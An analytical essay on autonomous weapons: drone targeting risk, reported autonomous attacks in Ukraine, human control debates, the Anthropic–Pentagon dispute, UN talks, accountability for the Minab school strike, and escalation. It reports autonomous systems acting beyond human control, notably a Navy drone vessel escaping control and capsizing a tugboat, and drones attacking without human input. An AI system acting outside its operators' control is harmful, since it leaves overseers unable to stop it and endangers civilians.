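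A drone's target profile affects the risk to civilians. Israel's Harpy homes in on the signals of air-defence radars, and few civilian objects give off similar signals. A drone that looks for trucks will come across plenty of civilian ones. A drone that looks for people would have to tell a soldier from a farmer, and a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or giving up.

Area and time matter because they determine how many civilian objects pass in front of the sensors. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide, so it searches 20 square kilometres an hour. It is looking for army trucks that have already driven off, and its software mistakes one in every hundred civilian vehicles for an army truck. After the drone has seen n civilian vehicles, the chance that it has attacked one of them is 1 − 0.99^n.

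| Search time | Busy district (5 civilian vehicles per km²) | Near-empty district (1 civilian vehicle per 10 km²) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 22% | 0.5% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 2% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 4% |

The drone and its software are the same in both districts, and only the officer's choice of area differs. A narrower target profile also lowers the risk. If the drone looked only for tanks and mistook one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank, its chance of a wrongful attack during an hour in the busy district would fall from 63 to about 10 per cent.

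The drone does better if the trucks are still there. If the busy district holds four of them and the software recognises three, the drone will find about three true matches for every false one, so roughly one attack in four will hit a civilian vehicle. That share depends heavily on whether the officer is right that the trucks have stayed put, and that belief becomes less reliable with every minute of flight.

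Each drone can explode only once, so it can hit at most one civilian vehicle by mistake. After the trucks had left, ten drones searching separate parts of the busy district for an hour would hit about six civilian vehicles on average.

A ship's gun stays with its crew, who can block the sectors where their own helicopter flies and turn on automatic fire only when they expect an attack. They can also switch it off, but not always in time. A missile that travels 300 metres a second and first appears six kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. Drone operators can intervene only while the radio link works. If jamming cuts it, they must rely on rules the designers built in, such as one that makes the drone destroy itself after a set time. Control can fail even in peacetime. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone vessel escaped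 human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the tugboat's captain.

All these choices depend on the weapon's software staying as it was when it was tested. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* discusses systems that keep learning from new data after deployment. Such a weapon may come to apply a different target profile from the one an officer approved, and an enemy could use camouflage or decoys to distort what it learns. People therefore also decide whether to let a weapon learn in the field, and allowing it can undo their other choices.

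### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly tested ten small drones against Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The story became public on 10 June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), in "Terminator mode" the drones cut their radio link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without human input. An earlier Small Wars Journal article reports two deaths, and *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports at least two.

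The only source for this account is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. Ukraine has not confirmed it, and its rules prohibit full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed, so he has an interest in showing that the technology works. A drone that has cut its link may also leave no video or operator's log, which makes the claim hard to check. The claim is still plausible, because the test needed only cheap drones and image recognition. The test may not have been the first of its kind. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones able to attack without a data link had pursued retreating fighters in Libya, though it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone.

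If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, people chose the area, the number of drones, the launch time and the mode. They seem to have put almost no limit on the target profile, since the drones were instructed to destroy whatever they came across. Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The safety of anyone whom the law protects therefore depended almost entirely on the choice of area.

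On a stretch of front that held only Russian soldiers, that choice could have kept civilians safe. It could not have protected a soldier who was badly wounded or trying to surrender, because he would have been in the same place as the others. For this reason, the ICRC warns that weapons aimed at people may breach the ban on giving "no quarter", which means fighting so that nobody survives. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

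### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left more evidence. The dead were a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian experts interviewed by the New York Times believe the drone was fully autonomous. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could steer them. Each carried a small Nvidia computer with images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with the view below to stay on course. The experts said the code also showed what kinds of objects the developers had trained the drone to attack.

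The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but a drone without an antenna could also fly to a fixed point on a map. The evidence that the drone chose its own target is in its code, and the published interpretation of that code comes from the Ukrainian side. Reporters saw and photographed two other drones from the attacks, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this.

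The drone never reached the propane tanks it was apparently looking for. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that civilians were sheltering nearby.

Software therefore had less influence over who died than the phrase "killer robot" implies. People decided to attack a petrol station in a city, where they could expect civilians, and to send explosives there in a machine nobody could call back. A remotely piloted drone might have hit the tanks and killed more people. But its pilot might have seen someone and turned away. The Russians gave up that possibility by leaving out the antenna.

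Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But they also selected a particular place, whereas the drones' users near Bakhmut reportedly only marked out an area. Operators who send a weapon against the propane tanks at a single petrol station have arguably determined the targets themselves, under the Geneva chair's distinction. The drone would probably still fit the UN's working description of an autonomous weapon, because it could apparently pick out propane tanks wherever it found them.

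### Whether judgement moves or disappears

Some lawyers and governments hold that letting a weapon select its target only moves human judgement to an earlier moment. On this view, a commander who has chosen the target profile, area and time has made the decision to attack, and remains responsible for the attack and for the precautions. Türkiye took this position in Geneva, saying that control need not be constant or direct in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon may act within limits a human has authorised beforehand, according to a United Nations transcript.

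Opponents reply that no human judges the particular person or object attacked. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes a machine that determines where, when and against what force is used. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that machine-learning systems can behave in ways their designers did not foresee, so nobody can fully predict the choices a commander is supposed to have made in advance.

Artillery is a test for both views. A gun crew that shells a trench does not know who is in it, and few people would say that human judgement was missing. But the crew know where the shell will land and when, to within seconds. Someone who launches a loitering drone knows only the limits of its search. If the limits are a square kilometre of open sea and ten minutes, the difference from artillery is small. If they are a whole district and two hours, civilians may arrive, soldiers surrender and trucks leave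 after the launch, so the situation that person judged may no longer exist.

With the link cut, that person also can no longer cancel the attack or learn that the target is not military. Designers can build in some substitutes, such as a rule that the drone must not attack a truck with people beside it, but these rules cover only situations that somebody thought of in advance.

The claim that autonomous weapons only move human judgement earlier is convincing when a weapon's limits are narrow, but less so as they widen. A stronger objection is that a person must weigh each individual death. That would rule out even a narrowly limited weapon, but also much ordinary shelling and bombing. Critics can reply that shelling a trench is different from having software sort people into those it will kill and those it will not. That is a moral argument about how people may be treated, and better accuracy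 would not answer it.

### What counts as meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the demand that people understand, direct and answer for each use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, and it caught on partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what it meant.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant facts around it and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted moral responsibility for it. A drone that attacks everything in its area fails the first condition if a soldier surrenders, because the surrender ought to stop the attack but has no effect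 on it. The drone may still meet the second condition, because whoever set it to attack that way knew what would follow. A person can therefore be fully answerable for a weapon that is badly controlled.

Diplomats have been more practical and counted limits set before launch as a form of control. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* reports that an earlier summary by the chair of the talks also listed the required interaction between human and machine. The chair's summary does not specify how tight the limits have to be.

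### National rules

The US directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, does not settle that either. An August 2026 article in Small Wars Journal treats the 2023 version as current, and the change the Pentagon approved in April 2026 was to its targeting doctrine, not the directive.

The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its users' intentions, or else stop or request further input. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. The United States has explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement does not require manual control.

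The directive therefore allows a weapon to select its own targets if the reviewers approve it. Its limits on time and area are useful, but the word "appropriate" leaves much to the reviewers' judgment. Gerald Mako argues in his Small Wars Journal article that the Pentagon should specify when commanders may and may not take people out of the loop, especially where the enemy is jamming radio links.

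According to Outlook India, China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that weapons must remain under human control, but it did not define control. Ukraine has a more specific rule, which bans autonomy in the final stage of an attack. But it is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. Removing that person may take little more than a software change, so the ban depends on commanders' willingness to follow it under pressure.

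### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can set limits too, and the AI company Anthropic tried to. The US military was using its Claude model, and early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded terms that would let it use the model for any lawful purpose. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

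Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he did not oppose them in principle. He objected that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve their reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote publicly that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it was asking only to be allowed all lawful uses and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked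 the measures, though the litigation continued.

Hehir, who campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, calls the government's response "attempted retaliation". Both sides said they did not want fully autonomous weapons at the time, but they disagreed about who could change that position. The Pentagon can revise its own policy at any time, while a contract clause stays until both sides agree to drop it. The Pentagon's directive already permits autonomous weapons after review, so a right to every lawful use would have covered them. The Pentagon's reply has some merit too, because voters can remove a government that sets bad limits for its army, but not the management of a private company.

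A supplier's refusal would not have stopped either of the two attacks in Ukraine. The computer in the Russian drones costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia identified the part as its own from the newspaper's photographs. It denied selling the part in Russia, but said that resellers stock it widely and that it cannot track where each one goes.

### The text of September and the conference of November

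Rules that applied to every army would have to come from states jointly. On 4 September 2026 the experts' group of the UN weapons convention adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument. According to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026), all 128 parties to the convention agreed. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. They include the working description of an autonomous weapon, details of how people exercise control and judgement, and measures to reduce risk from design to use. Those measures rest on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

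Austria's delegate welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had introduced deletions and other changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The ICRC had already criticised the draft's omissions in August and proposed two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", nearly the same words the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines uses to define a mine. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. An earlier draft had contained this restriction.

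These additions would have prohibited both attacks in Ukraine. The ban on targeting people would have ruled out the test near Bakhmut without anyone having to prove that a particular soldier was surrendering. The restriction to military objects would have barred the Russian drone from targeting a petrol station's propane tanks, which can become a lawful target only through their use, purpose or location. It would also bar an army from sending such a weapon against a warehouse, even one that does hold rockets. The ICRC accepts this limit because the rockets may be gone before the weapon arrives.

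The ICRC's other reasons concern use outside the battlefield. Police forces might adopt weapons that target people, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm the law exists to prevent. No published comparison supports the claim about reducing harm, or Arkin's similar claim.

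The September text is not legally binding. Just Security's *What to Watch For at This Week’s Pivotal International Meeting* explains that the group's agreed conclusions could form the basis of a treaty, or become customary law if states act on them and regard them as obligatory. Türkiye tried to prevent both outcomes by stating that the text did not reflect settled customary law and should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

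Before the review conference of 16 to 20 November, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiations. The conference ended a day late, on 21 November, with a weaker agreement. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president, Julien Thoni, explains that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* gives the word as "elaborate" and the deadline as 2028. A majority wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

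Because the convention works by consensus, a single state can block a proposal that all the others support. The General Assembly, which can act without consensus, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and held its own meeting on the subject the following May. States have also negotiated outside the convention before. In the 1990s, those dissatisfied with its rules on landmines negotiated a separate treaty banning all anti-personnel mines, which they finished in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and Ukraine, which did, moved to leave it in 2025 while fighting Russia.

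## Who can be held accountable for a wrongful attack

When a soldier shoots a prisoner, prosecutors know whom to charge. But when an autonomous drone hits a school bus that its software took for an army truck, many people helped cause the deaths, and none of them chose the bus as a target. Some philosophers think nobody can fairly be blamed in a case like this, a problem they call the responsibility gap.

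### Why there might be nobody to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*. He started from the old idea that people are responsible for an event only if they could foresee it and had some control over it. With an ordinary machine, operators who follow the manufacturer's manual know what the machine will do and are responsible for how they use it. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules as it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do next. Matthias concluded that people must either do without such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm the machines cause.

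Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asked whom a court could try. The programmers may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and they could not foresee every choice it would make. The commander ordered the mission but had no control over this attack. The machine chose to attack, but Sparrow thinks we can hold it responsible only if we can punish it, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. He compared the weapon to a child soldier, whom adults cannot fully control but who is too young to bear full blame. Sparrow also believes that an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

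Sparrow's argument depends on the aircraft acting for reasons of its own. The software in today's drones mostly compares a camera image with patterns it learned before launch, and testers can measure how often it is wrong. They can therefore foresee that it will hit some buses, though not which ones. Drunk drivers are likewise held responsible even though they cannot foresee whom they will hit.

### The commander who takes the risk

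On this view, the officer who launches a weapon accepts its known faults. The drone in the earlier example mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for an army truck, and if it spends an hour over a busy district after the trucks have left, there is a 63 per cent chance of a wrongful attack. An officer who knows these figures and launches anyway is about as responsible as a gun crew that shells the street. An officer who doesn't know them because nobody tested the drone is hardly less responsible, since sending an untested weapon among civilians is also reckless.

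The careful officer's attack in the near-empty district carried a 2 per cent risk. If a family dies there after good testing and a sound decision, perhaps nobody has done anything wrong. This is a real gap in accountability, but a shell with a defective fuse can leave the same gap. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the important moral question is whether an army spreads such risks fairly, and that the public has a duty to regulate how companies design and build the weapons.

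The reply is weaker if the test figures are wrong. An enemy may have changed its camouflage since the tests, or a manufacturer may have tested the software only in good weather. The officer then took the risk believing it was small when it was not, and responsibility shifts to whoever vouched for the figures, if that person can be identified.

### Sharing responsibility and designing for it

More than one person can be fully responsible for the same act. Two people who rob a bank together are each punished for the whole robbery. But both robbers intend the robbery, whereas a wrongful strike may result from a dozen small lapses, none serious enough to punish. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

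Spreading responsibility across several people can make a wrongful attack more likely. Suppose five people review a target and each would miss a particular mistake 30 per cent of the time. If they check independently, all five miss it about once in 400 cases. If only the first checks and the others rely on that check, the mistake gets through 30 per cent of the time. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) makes this point about targeting with AI and calls the diffusion of responsibility a risk factor in itself.

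Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for meaningful human control, often called tracking and tracing, can guide the design of a system that avoids this. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts. To meet it, the software could show when somebody last confirmed that the warehouse at the edge of town held rockets, and remove the warehouse from the list once that confirmation was a few days old. The tracing condition requires that somebody can answer for the outcome. To meet it, the army could require a trained officer to sign for each target, and keep a record of what the officer saw. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, recommends such logs because classified and opaque systems make it hard for investigators to reconstruct a decision.

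An army could satisfy the tracing requirement on paper by naming an officer who has no time to check targets and no authority to refuse them. The officer's approval supports accountability only if the officer could have refused.

### What a criminal court would have to prove

Philosophers ask who deserves blame, but a court also has to establish what the accused was thinking. An officer who knows that a building is a school and orders an attack on it acts with intent. One who realises that it may well be a school and attacks anyway is reckless. One who ought to have realised this but didn't is negligent.

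The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. Kumar (2026) explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view, ruling in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so "willfully". US military lawyers generally use the word only for deliberate acts. Hathaway and Khan (2024) found in *"Mistakes" in War* that international courts have been inconsistent, but that several have accepted recklessness. Negligence alone is not enough under any of these readings.

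Software makes recklessness harder to prove. An officer who suspects that the data are out of date but approves the strike may be reckless, while one who trusts the system completely is at most negligent. Automation bias could therefore serve as a defence, and the officers who question the system least would be the hardest to convict. Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that someone accepted the risk. A court could infer that an officer who ignored an obvious school had accepted it, but would have to rule out that the officer simply trusted the software.

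Command responsibility does not cover a wrongful attack by an autonomous weapon if no subordinate had a guilty mind. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders answer for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, but the rule applies only if someone under the commander committed a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one.

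National law can set a lower bar for prosecution. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* suggests prosecuting American service members for dereliction of duty, which covers negligent failure to do one's job, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit civilians. However, the charge does not apply to civilian officials or contractors, and it treats the failure as a breach of military discipline, which may seem an inadequate way to describe killing civilians.

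### What a state owes

A state can be held responsible for a wrongful attack without proof of what any officer was thinking. Under a 1907 Hague convention that the United States joined, a state that breaks the rules of land warfare is liable for compensation and is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. If an officer unlawfully launches an autonomous weapon, the state is still responsible even if software chose the target.

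A state is responsible only if it breached international law, and an army that took every feasible precaution may not have done so. The victims also need a court with jurisdiction over the state. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims without admitting liability.

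The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious wrongs in war even when no individual is criminally guilty. A 1972 treaty on space objects is a precedent for going further and dropping the requirement of fault. Under the treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, however careful the launch. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

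The effect of no-fault liability would depend on the size of the payment. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones and 20 of them each kill a civilian by mistake. Better sensors would cost $1 million for the whole batch and halve the deaths. Pentagon rules from 2020 suggested a voluntary payment of about $5,000 for a death. At that rate the sensors would save $50,000 in payments, and an army that considered only money wouldn't buy them. At $250,000 a death, roughly what the airliner's families received on average, they would save $2.5 million. No-fault liability would also give states a new reason to deny that a strike was theirs, and rich states might decide that paying for wrongful deaths makes them acceptable.

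### How rarely anyone answered before

Armies seldom punish people for mistaken strikes by ordinary weapons, so the responsibility gap matters less than it otherwise would. In 2015 a US gunship killed 42 patients and staff at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military disciplined 16 people and decided that nobody had committed a war crime. Hathaway and Khan, who drew on the military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, conclude that such mistakes are much more common than officials acknowledge and that generally nobody is held responsible. After the 2021 Kabul strike, commanders also recommended no action on accountability.

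The closest precedent for a target chosen from bad data is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which the United States relied on an outdated map and killed three Chinese journalists. The American government paid compensation. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, which shows that responsibility can be spread thinly even without software.

Autonomous weapons could make it harder to hold anyone accountable for a wrongful attack. When a gunner shells the wrong house, there is usually someone to question about why. A drone without a radio link may leave no record, as with the reported test near Bakhmut, and the officer who launched it can truthfully say that it selected its target after launch.

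### The operator as crumple zone

The opposite failure is for a person to take too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the nearest operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open while a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed, yet early accounts stressed operator error.

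An even clearer example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been watching a phone and bore some blame, but the company had decided how the car would detect pedestrians and how many people would sit in it.

A few cases cannot show how often this happens, but experiments have tested parts of the claim. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for a pedestrian killed by a car that a human and a machine were driving together. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. This supports Elish's claim for accidents in which the operator also made an error, which are probably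 the majority.

Following a machine's advice can also protect a person from blame. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) gave a representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which AI recommended either standard or unusual care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less liable than those who rejected it. Rejecting unusual advice gave doctors no similar protection. If military investigators think like these participants, an officer who wrongly overrules the software will be in more trouble than one who wrongly follows it, so officers will learn to follow it.

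In an experiment, James Igoe Walsh (2015) found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon did the harm, and blamed its designers and programmers as well. In a study by Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019), each participant read about a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone choosing between striking a terrorist compound, at the risk of killing a child, and calling off the strike, at the risk of a terrorist attack. Of those who read about the AI, 72 per cent were comfortable judging it morally, against 51 per cent for the autonomous drone. Among people willing to judge, more than 80 per cent thought the strike should go ahead, whether a person or a machine made the decision. They assigned blame differently to people and machines, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the choice.

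So the public does not seem to see the responsibility gap that Sparrow does. This is weak evidence that the blame is fair, since people might blame a general only because they want to blame somebody. The experiments also gave participants the facts, so they never had to find out who knew what.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. Counts of the dead vary, with some as high as 175. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. According to Just Security, the principal moved children into a prayer room after the first missile and called their parents, and the next missile hit that room.

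The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. A wall had separated it from the base since 2016, and satellite images from 2018 show painted walls and a football pitch. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as military, and officers at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, used that entry to set the coordinates.

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. They said that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, the administration's demand for an overwhelming first blow left staff little time to finalise targets. Staff fed the old entry into Palantir's Maven system, and the school came out as a recommended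 target for the first day. Work on the target lists, which had once taken hours, took several minutes. The Pentagon had also cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

Accounts of the software's role have changed. In March officials thought AI an unlikely cause, and Bo accepted that human error was the key factor. By September the officials said that some staff had relied on Maven too much and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Both accounts can be right. People had mislabelled the school, and no algorithm mistook it for a barracks, but staff who believe that software is checking the data have less reason to check it themselves. They seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong, an error of omission that none of the experiments on automation bias measured.

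Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software had failed. After the strike, it added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags contradictions. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some. Bo had written in March that platforms of this kind could already flag old data. If Centcom's staff had that feature and did not use it, the failure was theirs. If they did not have it, somebody had approved Maven for this work without it.

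### Who could answer for Minab

The problem of many hands fits this case much better than Matthias's argument does, because people controlled every step and anyone with a commercial satellite image could have foreseen the result. An analyst noticed the school but could not stop the strike. The lawyers probably reviewed a file that listed the building as military. The officers who set the coordinates failed to check a fixed site that had been a school for about a decade, and they are the most likely candidates for a charge of dereliction. Their superiors set the pace, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the teams that might have questioned the target. A review by those teams was routine but not mandatory, and it's unclear whether it would have caught the mistake.

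Lawyers disagree about whether anyone committed a war crime. In March, Boothby (2026) wrote in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the attack appeared to break the rules protecting civilians, but would be a war crime only if someone had intentionally directed it at civilians with the required knowledge. Just Security also thought a prosecution under the Rome Statute unlikely on the facts then known. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* reaches a similar conclusion and also faults Iran for putting a school beside a naval base. Iran may well have breached the law by doing so, but American officers still had to check what they were about to hit.

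A UN fact-finding mission went further in September. It interviewed 73 people, studied satellite images and video, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission thought the failure to update the data "went beyond mere negligence", because the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object. This is a finding that a country was reckless, whereas a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was aware of the risk.

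CNN found that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated targeting data, according to Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), so one of them could be accountable for the strike. A commander who read a warning about the school site and approved the strike without another look was probably reckless. A general notice that parts of the database were old would be much weaker evidence of recklessness. It also matters whether anyone watched the first explosion before the later missiles struck, because the duty to cancel an attack lasts until the weapon arrives.

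### What has followed

In testimony to Congress in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, linked the explosion at the school to an American strike. The government has still not accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. But officials say that some Pentagon staff knew within hours, and that the investigation has been almost complete for months. In October advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release. The Pentagon had published nothing by 27 November.

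Iran has turned to the courts, and its vice-president for legal affairs said it had submitted evidence in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying Iranian media. Claims for damages are unlikely to succeed there. American law bars most claims over combat, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld the rule that one country's courts cannot hear such claims against another over its armed forces' actions in war. Iran is also considering the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, so Iran would first have to accept the court's jurisdiction, which could expose its own officials to prosecution.

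On 24 November a court in Tehran began hearing the families' claim for damages against the United States, its president and Israel's leaders, none of whom sent a representative. According to the Tehran Times article *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*, an AI expert testified that using software does not relieve people of the duty to verify a target. The court may well rule for the families, but it has no obvious way to make the United States pay.

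A father spent four days searching morgues and hospitals before he found his son's remains. He told the news agency EFE, in an article published by ABC Color, that he wants an apology and a trial. He also wants to know how a country with the best satellites came to attack the school. The Pentagon could answer much of that question by publishing its report.

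## Escalation when machines act or react

Investigators have spent months establishing why American missiles hit the school in Minab, but a government attacked in peacetime may have only minutes or hours to decide whether the attack was deliberate. If it mistakes an accident for a deliberate attack and retaliates, it can start a war that neither side wanted.

Machines affect the decision to escalate in four ways. Faster weapons and software leave less time to decide. An autonomous weapon can malfunction in a way that looks like a deliberate attack. Drones let states risk equipment instead of people. And a state can threaten to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons automatically, so that its leaders could not back down at the last moment. A machine may calm a crisis when a state loses a drone instead of a crew, though people often treat all four effects as one worry that AI will cause wars.

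### Less time to decide

In 2015 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, spoke of fighting at "machine speed". A force that finds and hits targets faster than its enemy can react has a large advantage. The enemy may fear that in a war it would lose its headquarters and missiles before its leaders could meet. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that this fear could push a nuclear-armed state towards two risky practices. One is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before anything has exploded. The other is pre-delegation, which gives lower-ranking officers authority to launch without a new order. Both protect a state against a first strike that kills its leaders, but they make a mistake harder to stop.

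Each side's software could also react to the other's. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of similar "flash wars". Share prices soon recovered, but losses in war, such as a sunk ship, can't be reversed.

Speed can also help, because software that recognises a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to think. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and staff need 12 minutes to confirm the launch. If software cuts that to four, leaders gain eight minutes, unless the other side cancels the gain by building faster missiles. How much those minutes matter depends on how much leaders should trust the alarm.

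### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a satellite system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the days when there is no attack, or about once in three years. To know what an alarm means, an officer also needs the prior, which is the chance of an attack before the alarm sounded. If the prior is p, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of attack after an alarm = 0.99p ÷ (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p))

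On an ordinary day, the prior probability of an attack might be one in a million. In a billion such days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be only about 0.1 per cent.

In a severe crisis, the prior probability of an attack on any given day might be 1 per cent. In 10,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about ten false alarms. The same alarm would then mean a 91 per cent chance of attack.

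A second sensor helps a great deal if it works independently. The last column of the table assumes that ground radar has the same error rates as the satellites and detects nothing.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After a satellite alarm | If ground radar then sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |

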